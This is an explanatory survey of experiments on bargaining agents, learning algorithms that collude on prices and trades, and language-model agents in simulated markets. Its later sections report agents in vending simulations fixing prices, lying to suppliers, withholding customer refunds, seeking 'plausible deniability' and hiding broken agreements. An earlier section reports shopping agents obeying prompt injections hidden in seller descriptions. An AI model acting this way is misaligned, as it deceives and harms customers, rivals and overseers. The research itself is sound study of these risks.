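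An experiment led by Google DeepMind suggests that agents do not create the most value when they are generous. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*) designed a game in which three players trade coloured chips over nine turns. Everyone values a green chip at 50 cents, but each player has a private value for each of the other colours, between 10 cents and $1. On each turn, one player offers chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two decide whether to accept.

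The researchers recruited 216 people, who played in groups of three and kept their winnings. They then repeated every game with the same chips and values, using groups of language-model agents and groups of "Bayesian agents", which are rule-based agents written for this game. A Bayesian agent starts with every value that the others might place on their chips, proposes the trade with the highest expected profit, and learns from the response. If a player refuses to give up a red chip for a green one, for instance, that player must value a red chip at 50 cents or more.

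The Bayesian groups created the most surplus. In the simplest version of the game, they reached 74% of the maximum, even though other players often rejected their offers. GPT-4o groups did about as well as people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro groups did worse.

People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, while Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave. The language models made cautious offers that earned them little, and sometimes gave away five chips for one. In the March 2026 version of the study, Qian and colleagues add that other language models usually accepted such offers, while people's offers were refused more often.

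A greedy offer can create more value than a fair one because it may move more chips to the player who values them more. Suppose a red chip is worth 90 cents to Ann and 20 cents to Ben, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to each of them. Each red chip Ben trades to Ann then adds 70 cents to the total, however many green chips she gives him. If she swaps one green for one red, she gains 40 cents and he gains 30. If she gets two reds for one green, she gains $1.30 and he gains 10 cents. The second trade is much less equal, but it creates twice as much surplus.

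Such agents might not do as well against people. The agents assumed that other players would accept any profitable offer, which was true in these games because the other players were programs that followed the same rule. Ben, however, might refuse 10 cents out of irritation. The language models were also from 2024. *PieArena* (2026), a comparison that included 167 negotiation sessions at a business school, concluded that the best language-model agents now negotiate at the level of MBA students.

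### Both sides can gain while the total falls

Hard bargaining can also shrink the surplus. Erdogan and colleagues had pairs of agents trade two kinds of goods, with each agent holding mostly what the other wanted. In some games each agent had information only about which good the other preferred, and in others it had the exact value of each good to the other.

Suppose each agent's goods are worth $1 apiece to itself and $3 apiece to the other agent. If they swap two for two, each gains $4, for a total of $8. If the first agent instead gives one and gets two, it gains $5 and the other gains $1, for a total of only $6. Erdogan and colleagues describe a pair of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that found the best possible swap when they knew only each other's preferences, but made a one-for-two swap that achieved 75% of the possible gain when they knew the exact values.

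The researchers call a counteroffer extractive if it raises the proposer's gain while reducing both the other side's gain and the total. GPT-6 Sol made more extractive counteroffers when it knew the exact values, and its average result fell from 97.7% of the possible gain to 90.8%. Knowing the exact values helped some other models find better trades. Claude Sonnet 5's average rose from 72.1% to 85.6%, despite the bad swap described above.

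The losses were larger in an auction with three buyers and three sellers, who could each name only one price. When the agents had everyone's values and costs, the sellers asked for more and most of the buyers offered less, so many worthwhile trades failed. Claude Opus 5.5's share of the possible gain fell from 94.6% when it had only the traders' ranking to 64.1% when it had full information. Gode and Sunder's random traders captured about 99%, but their task was easier because they could try again after a failed bid.

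Any trade between agents that respect their own limits leaves both at least as well off, even if they pick prices at random, so gains on both sides don't show that the agents cooperated. A better test is to compare their deal with the best one available. By that standard, the two Claude agents that ended with $6 instead of $8 cooperated only in part. A friendly manner is also weak evidence of cooperation, since the generous offers in the chip game created less value than the greedy ones.

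### Choosing among many sellers

In most of these experiments, each agent has only one trading partner. If a customer's agent can turn to other sellers, competition should limit how much any seller can take. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which shares several Microsoft authors with *The Agentic Economy*, tested this by simulating a town with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, and a similar market for building contractors. Language-model agents represented both buyers and sellers.

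A customer might want a certain dish at a restaurant with live music. The customer's agent had to search for suitable restaurants, ask them questions, compare their offers and pay. The researchers set the value of a suitable meal at twice its average price. If the average was $11, the meal was worth $22, so a customer who paid $10 for it gained $12. A customer who paid $10 at a restaurant without live music lost the $10. The researchers added up the customers' gains but didn't count the restaurants' profits, so a lower price improved the score even when it only moved money from a restaurant to a customer.

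When the search tool showed each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible score. They did worse when they had to write their own search queries, though the stronger models still beat a simulated customer who chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored everything else. These results support the optimists' claim that agents can use conversation to gather information with little effort.

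But customers did worse when their agents had more options. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants however many they saw. If these agents had to choose among the forty plumbers that Rothschild and colleagues describe, they would probably contact a few and hire the first to reply.

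The agents chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever chose the third. This does no harm if the other offers are no better, but if businesses notice the habit, they will compete to answer quickly and have less reason to cut their prices.

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat. Some made up awards or happy customers, and others hid commands in their descriptions for agents to choose them (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but GPT-4o and two small open models often fell for them. Prompt injection frequently led these models to send all of their payments to the cheating businesses. That profit is extraction, because a fake award takes sales from honest rivals without improving the meal.

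Newer models may search more patiently and be harder to fool. A bigger limitation is that nobody in this market learned from experience. Real restaurants would see which offers won and adjust. They might answer faster or cut their prices, or their agents might discover that they all earn more if none of them cuts prices.

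## How learning algorithms come to collude without communicating

Economists have simulated how software could learn to collude without being told to cooperate. Most of these simulations use learning agents that are far simpler than a language model and treat a rival's price as just another market condition.

### How an agent learns what a price is worth

The usual method is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The agent keeps a table with a row for each state, or situation, it might face and a column for each action it could take. Each entry estimates the total profit from taking that action now and the best-rated actions afterwards. Future profit counts for somewhat less than present profit.

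Suppose two shops sell the same lamp, and each charges either $10 or $8. If both charge $10, each earns $50 a day, and if both charge $8, each earns $40. If only one charges $8, it earns $80 and the other earns $10. A dollar of profit tomorrow counts as 95 cents today. Partway through training, one shop's agent might have this table:

| Yesterday's prices | Value of charging $10 | Value of charging $8 |
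|---|---|---|
| Both $10 | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| Anything else | $770 | $800 |

The agent normally picks the highest entry in its current row. After a day when both shops charged $10, it therefore charges $8 and earns $80. The next day it is in the bottom row, where the best entry is $800. This experience suggests that the price cut was worth $80 + 0.95 × $800 = $840, much less than the $1,100 in the table. The agent moves the entry part of the way towards the new figure:

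new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [profit + δ × max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the entry for action *a* in state *s*, δ is the discount of 0.95, and max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the best entry in the next day's row. The learning rate, α, sets how much weight the latest experience gets. If α is 0.15, the entry falls to 0.85 × $1,100 + 0.15 × $840 = $1,061. If the same thing happens twice more, the entry drops just below $1,000, and the agent starts charging $10 after a day of high prices. The agent learns this from its record that price cuts tend to come before bad days, without any model of the other shop.

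The agent explores by picking some actions at random, often at first and less often as training goes on. If it always picked the action with the highest entry, it would never find out whether it had underrated the others.

Q-learning provably finds the best strategy, under certain conditions, when a single agent learns in a market that doesn't change. That guarantee no longer holds when two agents learn at once, because each keeps changing the market the other is learning about, so researchers have to run simulations to see what happens.

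### Two sellers that keep their prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the simulation on which much of the later research builds. Two agents sold similar products and set their prices at the same time in each round. If we treat the model's units as dollars, each product cost $1 to make, competition would lead to a price of about $1.47, and a cartel would charge about $1.93. Each agent chose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round, so its table covered 15 × 15 = 225 states and had 3,375 entries, one for each possible price in each state. The agents could not send messages and started with no knowledge of the market.

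The researchers measured collusion with a profit index:

Δ = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 if the agents earn what they would under competition, and 1 if they earn what a cartel would. Suppose each seller would earn $100 under competition and $150 in a cartel. If each earns $142.50, the index is 42.5 ÷ 50 = 0.85. The index averaged 0.85 in the main version of the experiment. Calvano and colleagues also tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and the average index stayed between 0.70 and 0.90.

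The agents often settled on a price of $1.78, about 21% above the competitive price. Under the model's demand formula, about 17% of customers buy from neither seller at that price, compared with about 6% at the competitive price. Some of the surplus is therefore lost, as it was when only one of the two bicycles sold.

The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four, a slower decline than in experiments with people. Collusion weakened more when one seller entered and left the market at random, but the agents still stayed well above the competitive level.

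### Punishment or habit?

Once the agents had settled on high prices, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for one round. If both had been charging $1.78, the other agent typically dropped to about $1.54 in the next round. Both then raised their prices again, and in most cases they returned to their original prices after five to seven rounds. The agent that cut its price lost money overall by doing so in more than 95% of cases.

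Economists call such a response punishment, and many regard it as the mark of true collusion because it gives each seller a reason not to undercut. The index was low when the agents couldn't remember past prices or gave little weight to future profit. Both results fit this reading, since the threat of a price war shouldn't work in either case.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents and found the same high prices and price wars. But a price war also broke out when they forced one agent to raise its price to the cartel level, which a colluding rival would have little reason to punish.

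They then calculated the most profitable plan each agent could have followed against its partner's learned strategy. A one-round price cut usually lost money, as before, but the best plan would have raised the agent's profit by 17.5% on average. The average increase was 10.4% for five pairs that trained until their strategies were stable, as in the original experiment. On this evidence, prices stay high because neither agent tries the more profitable plan.

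The researchers also switched off learning and gave the agents new partners from other training runs. An index like the one above, but based on prices, fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had also swapped partners, but with learning left on. Their profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 and then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. Agents that had learned a general strategy of punishing price cuts should have kept using it with new partners, so each pair seems to have learned behavior that works only between the two of them.

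Sellers could still, in principle, learn to punish price cuts. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning sellers adopt a "grim trigger", charging a high price until somebody undercuts it and the competitive price forever after. But a price war that follows a price cut does not by itself show that sellers have learned such a rule. Customers pay $1.78 whether the sellers are following a rule or a habit, but the difference matters to a regulator, because replacing one of the agents would break up a habit, at least until the new pair had formed its own.

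### Why informed traders earn more by trading less

Shops can see each other's prices, but traders on an exchange usually don't know who placed which order. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether learning agents can collude without that information. They started from a model the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985.

In Kyle's model, one trader knows what an asset is worth. Noise traders also place orders, and a market maker sees only the total. Heavy buying may come only from noise traders, but it is more likely when the informed trader has good news, so the market maker raises the price in proportion to the total order. The informed trader's purchases therefore raise the price. An order big enough to push the price up to the asset's value would earn nothing, so the trader buys less than that.

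When there are two informed traders, each one's purchases also raise the price for the other. Suppose a share is worth $100 on average, both traders learn that today it is worth $112, and every share they order raises the price by one cent. Leaving noise traders aside for the moment, their profits depend on their orders like this:

| Shares ordered | Price | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
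|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 400 | $108 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 300 and 300 | $106 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| 450 and 300 | $107.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

Under competition both traders order 400 shares, because that is the best reply to a rival who orders 400. If both cut their orders to 300, they buy fewer shares but pay $2 less for each, and both earn $200 more. Either could then earn even more by raising its order to 450, the same temptation the bicycle sellers faced. The smaller orders also make the price less accurate, since it stops at $106 instead of $108 when the share is worth $112.

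Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with Q-learning agents, usually two of them, and repeated the market with a new short-lived asset in each round. Each agent's inputs were the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price. The researchers also added investors who ignore news about the asset, buying when the price is below its long-run average value and selling when it is above. These investors could be pension funds protecting themselves against a loss, or people who trade on patterns in price charts.

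### Threats in a quiet market

When many investors ignored the news and noise traders placed only small orders, the two agents earned about 10% more than they would have under competition, and their profit index was about 0.75. They behaved much as the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described in their 1984 theory of collusion between rivals who can't observe each other directly. In that theory, the rivals follow a price-trigger strategy, holding back as long as the price stays near the level they expect and competing hard for a while if it moves too far.

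In the example, the price should be $106 when both traders hold back. If noise traders rarely order more than ten shares, they rarely move the price by more than ten cents, so a price of $107.50 shows that somebody ordered too much. Suppose both traders respond by ordering 400 shares in each of the next two rounds. This costs the defector $200 a round, so it takes both rounds to outweigh the extra $225 it gained by defecting.

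To look for such a threshold, Dou and colleagues added unexpected noise orders after the agents had finished training. The smallest order had no effect. Three larger ones differed greatly in size, but each led the agents to trade more aggressively in the next round by a similar amount. When the researchers removed the last price from the agents' memory, the index fell to zero.

The agents arrive at this strategy without reasoning about each other. Early in training, both trade mostly at random, and big orders are the safer choice against a random opponent. As the agents explore less, both therefore place big orders, the price moves a long way and profits are poor. This lowers the values in the table for actions taken after a large price move. A big order after a calm round leads to that situation, so its value gradually falls too, until it is below the value of a small order. From then on,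 the agents trade cautiously after calm rounds and aggressively after large price moves.

Dou and colleagues report that no small change in strategy would have helped either agent. This result calls for some caution, because in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's experiments with pricing agents, the profitable alternative was a completely new plan, which a check of small changes could miss.

### Bad luck in a noisy market

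If noise traders place large orders, other traders can't tell from the price whether an informed trader has defected. Dou and colleagues prove that a price-trigger strategy can't sustain collusion in such a market, even between perfectly rational traders. Their agents still earned more than they would have under competition, because they had learned to avoid large orders.

Suppose noise traders happen to buy at the same time as the agents and push the price up by an extra $10. That costs an agent $4,000 if it ordered 400 shares, but only $3,000 if it ordered 300. Good luck helps a big order just as much as bad luck hurts it, but its effect on learning doesn't last. The agent places more big orders, and ordinary results soon correct its inflated estimate of how profitable they are. After a very unlucky big order, the agent stops placing them, so nothing corrects an estimate that is now too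 low.

Eventually both agents undervalue big orders, and the smaller orders they prefer are close to what a cartel would choose. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" of the price-trigger strategy. When they forced one agent to trade more for a round, it earned more at the other's expense, and the other didn't respond. A lower learning rate reduces the problem because the agent averages over more of its past. Little collusion remained when both agents had the lowest rate.

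The index was lower at moderate levels of noise. At those levels, prices are too noisy to expose a defector reliably, but bad luck is not severe enough to make the algorithms give up big orders permanently. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, says that collusion appears when noise is low or high, "but not in the middle". The paper itself describes only a dip, with average profits above the competitive level however noisy prices were.

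How the agents collude also depends on how many investors ignore the news. When few do, the market maker concentrates on working out the asset's value from the orders it sees. Informed agents then have to trade cautiously to hide what they know, and they can infer too little about one another's orders from the price for a price trigger to work. In these simulations the agents colluded only by undervaluing big orders, however little the noise traders traded.

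### Who pays

Dou and colleagues report these average profits for a market with many investors who ignore the news:

| Noise trading | Each of the two agents | Investors who ignore news | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 54 | −108 | About 0 |
| High | 54 | −88 | −20 |
| Very high | 54.5 | 16 | −125 |

The market maker roughly broke even each time. When noise was very high, the investors who ignored the news made money too, because the noise traders' huge orders pushed prices so far from value that almost anyone who took the other side gained.

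The agents would earn most of their profit from their knowledge even under competition, so most of it is not extraction. In the quiet market, collusion raised profit by 10%, which is only about 5 of the 54. Collusion also made prices less accurate and reduced liquidity, which can harm people who never trade with the agents but rely on the price to judge what an asset is worth.

Dou and colleagues also increased the number of informed agents from two to as many as nine. Prices became more accurate in both quiet and noisy markets. In the quiet market the index fell once there were at least four agents, but in the noisy market it rose. Adding competitors may therefore do little to reduce collusion when it comes from a shared error, because each newcomer also learns to avoid big orders.

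### Selling a bubble to trend-followers

The agents in these experiments react to the previous round and don't plan a sequence of trades. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a follow-up by the same three researchers. Its agents also have a planning module that predicts how today's trades will change the market later, and its market includes trend-followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

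Suppose good news raises a share's value from $100 to $110. Two agents buy at an average of $105, and the rising price attracts trend-followers, who push it to $120. The agents sell to them at an average of $115, and the price falls back to $110. The agents make $10 a share, and the trend-followers are left with shares worth $5 less than they paid. After bad news, the agents can do the reverse by pushing the price too low and then buying.

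Coordinating on a bubble is harder than coordinating on smaller orders. Once the price reaches $120, each agent would gain by selling before the other, which could end the bubble early. An agent that spoils the scheme before a large bubble has formed is also difficult to punish. The simulated agents still learned combinations of price triggers that synchronised their buying and selling. Goldstein (2026) describes the reversal at the end as "crash-like".

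This resembles what Hall feared from Flo, his imaginary agent that profits by making price swings worse, except that here several agents do it together. It is also a clearer case of extraction than trading less, since the agents profit by moving the price away from value. But they adopted the scheme only when there was a lot of trend-following. Trend-followers who lost money this way for long enough might give up, and then the agents would have nobody to sell to.

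### Can there be collusion without an agreement?

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion". It ordinarily means a secret agreement, usually for a bad purpose, but the paper on informed traders describes its agents as having no "agreement, communication, or intent". Brown asks how agents can secretly agree without an agreement, or do wrong without intent.

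At least two definitions of collusion do not require intent. Dou and colleagues define it by behaviour. Their agents must earn more than they would under competition, and each must be able to gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) applies the term when agents earn more than they would under competition and a third party ends up worse off.

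Brown's objection is stronger for the noisy market than for the quiet one. In the quiet market, the two agents respond to each other's orders, so they are at least coordinating, even if neither has a concept of agreement. The agents in the noisy market have separately learned to undervalue big orders. They are making the same mistake, and calling this collusion could lead investigators to look for signals or threats that don't exist. Other traders still lose money, so the behaviour may deserve attention under another name.

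### Would real agents learn to do this?

Goldstein expects such results to carry over to real markets, but training takes a very long time. At typical settings, the pricing agents needed about 850,000 rounds to settle down, which would take more than a year and a half at one price change per minute. The informed traders needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds, which would take between eight months and about 1,600 years at one round per second, day and night.

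Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise long before learning is complete. Firms could also train their agents in a simulator, where a million rounds take little time. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a commentary on the paper by Dou and colleagues, Yang doubts that firms would have enough data for this, because market conditions vary so much between periods.

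Price collusion is also harder to achieve when agents train in a simulator, because an agent that one firm has trained privately will meet rivals it has never encountered. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents that hadn't trained together, most of the collusion vanished, even though every agent used the same learning method. To collude, firms would need to train their agents together or let them keep learning long enough to form new habits. Agents that have learned to avoid big orders should more easily keep doing so with new partners, since this habit doesn't depend on what the partner does.

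Real sellers also have more than 15 prices to choose from. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's experiments, the price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23 when the algorithms had 200 possible prices and the same amount of training. Longer training might restore some of the collusion, but that would make the time problem worse.

A further objection is that Dou and colleagues gave all their agents identical algorithms in the main experiments. They reply that real firms may rely on similar underlying models, and that collusion survived when they gave the two agents different learning rates. In the noisy market, however, when an agent with a very low rate traded against one with a high rate, the low-rate agent's index was about 1.2, which is better than an equal share of a cartel's profit, and the other's was about 0.1. Each firm therefore has a reason to lower its agent's learning rate, but if both do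 so, the index falls to about 0.2 for each.

Dou and colleagues think the agents would avoid this race. When they let agents choose their own learning rates, the agents settled on high ones, which kept the collusion going. But in practice firms choose the software, and the investor pressure Hall described would probably push them to upgrade even if it lowered profits for all of them.

The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes raised a more basic objection, that high prices may come from a flaw in how the agents learn. A standard Q-learning agent updates only its estimate for the action it took, so an agent that charges $10 learns nothing about what it would have earned at $8. The economists let agents calculate after each round what every possible price would have earned, and update all their estimates at once. Agents designed to maximize only immediate profit then learned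 to charge the competitive price.

In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues answer that the agents in that study explored mechanically, and maintain that agents which explore at random do learn real collusion. Dou and colleagues object that updating every entry requires an accurate model of the market, which a trading agent is unlikely to have. Their objection seems stronger for share trading than for shops. A shop can often estimate how many more lamps it would have sold at $8, but a trader estimating what a bigger order would have earned has to guess how the price and everyone else's orders would have changed.

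## Do language-model agents fix prices and deceive?

The pricing agents that Calvano and colleagues studied needed about 850,000 rounds to settle on high prices. A language model might need far fewer because its training data includes text about price wars and cartels. Economists have tested this in markets where rival sellers' agents see only each other's prices, so any collusion is tacit. In other experiments, the agents can also message each other and explicitly agree on a price, which competition law usually punishes.

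### High prices within 300 rounds

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market. Of the five models they tried, only GPT-4 reliably found the best price for a seller without rivals. Before each of the 300 rounds, each agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 earlier rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion.

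The researchers ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each. In the first, they repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything that undermined profitability. In the second, they reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Agents given the second version charged $1.69 on average, about midway between the competitive price of $1.47 and the cartel price of $1.92, and scored about 0.55 on the profit index (0 for competition, 1 for a cartel). Agents given the first version charged more, sometimes more than a cartel would, and earned nearly as much as a cartel.

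The reminder lowered prices even though it gave the agents no new information. Fish and colleagues asked agents with each version whether undercutting a competitor typically increases sales, and all of them said yes 20 times out of 20.

The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. To test this, the researchers went back to early rounds, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars and let it choose again, and it set substantially higher prices. Fear of a price war can't be the whole explanation, though, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned one.

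When Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer early profits, the average price stayed at $1.69, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. This is surprising because an agent that cares less about the future should worry less about a price war and so charge less. Wording also mattered in a separate auction experiment, in which two agents bid repeatedly for an item of known value. If the item was worth $100, agents reminded that low bids mean higher profits earned about $11.50 a round, while agents reminded that high bids win more often earned about 60 cents.

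In February 2026 the researchers repeated the pricing experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had led to the highest prices. Prices were still above the competitive level, averaging $1.79, or 22% higher. Profits were about halfway between the competitive and cartel levels, lower than GPT-4's had been.

### Sellers that use different models

Real competitors may buy their pricing agents from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether this prevents collusion in a version of the same market with four sellers, where the competitive price is $1.33 and a cartel would charge $2.05. The agents ran on the cheapest models from four companies and couldn't communicate. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. When all four sellers used the same model, the averages over the last 50 rounds were:

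| Model | Price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.91 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $2.29 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek Flash | $1.51 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 nano | $2.62 | −0.15 |

GPT-5 nano's sellers charged the most but earned less than they would have under competition, because their prices had drifted so high that many customers bought nothing. An investigator who looked only at profits would find no sign of collusion, even though customers were worse off than under a cartel. Something similar happened in four of the Gemini markets, where prices stayed at $3.00, the price every Gemini agent chose in the first round. Each seller earned less than half the competitive profit, and the agents described this in their notes as stable cooperation.

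Mixing the models didn't reliably reduce collusion. With two Gemini sellers and two Claude sellers, the index was 0.92, higher than for either model alone, but with one seller per model it fell to 0.02. The learning agents that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied mostly stopped colluding when they met new partners. Claude and Gemini agents, however, kept prices high together from early on, though they hadn't trained together in that market.

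Prices in these markets stayed high mainly because the Gemini and Claude agents opened high and soon stopped changing their prices, not because they reliably punished undercutting. After the first 30 rounds, when a rival newly undercut one of these agents, the agent cut its own price in the next round only about one time in five. A seller that charged a few cents less could therefore sell more without provoking much response, so Gemini, which did most to keep prices up, earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when they shared a market. When Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 agents different instructions, the agent that charged less also earned more.

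### Agreeing on a price by message

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes an auction in which three buyers and three sellers, all language-model agents, traded for eight rounds and could send each other private messages. They were told to maximise profit and given no suggestion of how to use the messages. Agents running on each of the 13 models tested, most of them from 2025, used the messages to fix prices. Sellers proposed minimum prices, told each other not to undercut and took turns winning the best trades. One agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the sellers had pushed the price from 66 to 83.

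Another language model, o3, read the records and scored each agent's conduct from 0 to 10 for illegality. Grok 4 scored at least 7 in 75% of its games, o3 itself in 51%, Claude Opus 4 in 36% and an early version of Grok 3 in 19%. These scores are a poor measure of harm to customers, because they don't compare prices with a competitive benchmark and some of the high ones went to sellers who had made a deal with a buyer. In one case, Claude Opus 4 offered to sell at 40 and asked the buyer to bid 64, so that they would trade at the midpoint of 52. This is closer to haggling than to a cartel, though it gets around the auction and may be unfair to the other sellers.

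The instructions may have encouraged this conduct. They described the agent as purely an "execution algorithm" and assigned risk checks to another system, so a model could have inferred that it was not responsible for complying with the law.

### Cartels among vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, has studied open price-fixing over a longer period. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and can email each other. *Andon Labs*, a web page about the company's work for Anthropic, quotes instructions to Claude Mythos Preview that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown.

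In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recruited all three rivals into a cartel. According to Claude World, they agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Futurism reports that when the others raised their prices, Opus wrote that its "pricing coordination worked". Opus also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers.

Opus 4.6 also deceived the people it dealt with. According to Claude World, it falsely told a supplier that it bought exclusively from them, and got a 40% discount. It avoided paying refunds to customers too. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the test includes suppliers who try to cheat the agent, but that doesn't justify withholding refunds from customers.

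Claude Opus 4.8, which followed in May, fixed prices less often. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no cases of the deception seen in earlier models. In one run, though, Opus 4.8 considered whether a rival might report it for colluding, decided that the rules allowed collusion and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. When it turned down a cartel, it usually cited the risk of punishment, while an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had more often cited ethics.

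Claude Fable 5 returned to the earlier pattern. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 sometimes accepted, and GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to form a cartel, but a larger share of its emails were also about coordination.

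In its written reasoning, Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization", which would give it "plausible deniability". Its awareness that no real customers were involved may have made this easier to justify. Despite colluding, it finished behind both of the other models in the Arena.

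NeuronFeed reports another case in which Fable 5 refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. A lawyer looking for an agreement might find none, but if the matching worked, customers would pay as much as they would under a cartel.

### Why a one-cent cut pays

In July 2026 Andon Labs tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 together. The agents emailed each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed a minimum selling price of $2.15. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Sol cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed.

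The prices show why this was tempting. Suppose 300 people a day each buy one bottle from the cheapest machine, and split evenly if the prices are equal. Andon Labs says customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so this is a reasonable simplification.

| Prices | Sol's daily profit | Each rival's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| All charge $2.15 | $65 | $65 |
| Sol charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $192 | $0 |
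| All charge $1.55 | $5 | $5 |

Sol earns an extra $127 on the first day by giving up one cent a bottle. If its rivals respond with a price war at $1.55, Sol earns $60 a day less than it would have by keeping the agreement, so the war must last at least three days to make the betrayal unprofitable. If the rivals take a week to notice, Sol gains $889 before they react, and the war must last at least 15 days.

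A seller therefore gains by hiding that it has broken an agreement. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell Kimi for a week, while both of Kimi's rivals undercut it. Punishing a cheat with a price war also hurts the sellers who start the war, so they may prefer to forgive. In an earlier run, Opus 4.8 tried to make the threat of a price war believable by telling a rival that Opus and its partner had enough money to outlast it.

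A fixed end date weakens the threat further. Nobody can punish a price cut on the last day of the year, so each seller has a reason to make one. If all the sellers expect that, they have nothing to lose by cutting prices a day earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each day before it. The agents formed cartels even though this reasoning implies that none should form.

Limited stock can protect a cartel even without threats. If each machine has only 100 bottles to sell each day and would sell them all at $2.15, cutting its price to $2.14 loses it a dollar a day. Sol had told the others that they would all sell out within a couple of days. If that was right, its price cut mainly let it sell out sooner, and the gain would depend on how quickly it could restock.

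Customers gain little when an agent breaks an agreement this way. They save one cent a bottle on the first day, and they save much more only if the rivals start a price war. Over the whole July test, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechFeed.

Opus 5 also invented rival bids when negotiating with suppliers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds that the model recognised that price-fixing broke US competition law but looked for a way around the law, and that it paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. Five days before Andon Labs published these results, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both findings could be right if the model behaves worse under competitive pressure than in an ordinary audit.

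### Ruinous prices and fake sellers

Sellers' agents can also compete too hard. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated five firms that sold the same product for a year and could not message each other. Each firm paid $1 per unit and $2 a day in overheads, and closed permanently if it ran out of money. Each customer compared a few firms and bought from the cheapest.

When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 67% of those run by GPT-5.4. They had undercut each other until they were selling at a loss. Final prices averaged $3.42 with Gemini 3 Flash and $3.69 with GPT-5.4, because the survivors had little competition left. All the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived, at an average price of $1.94.

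Perhaps these agents undercut each other because they sold identical goods, and a seller of identical goods loses every customer who sees a cheaper offer. Fish and colleagues' agents kept prices high in a market where the two sellers' goods differed slightly, so a seller that charged a little more kept most of its customers.

As a remedy, Karten and colleagues told some firms never to sell below cost and not to follow rivals' price cuts. When each customer saw only one firm, three of these "stabilizing firms" kept bankruptcies to 20% or less with every model. When customers compared three firms, more than 80% still failed in the Gemini and GPT-5.4 markets. When customers compared all five, at least 65% failed even if every firm had the new instructions. A firm that holds its price probably still fails if a slightly cheaper rival takes all the customers.

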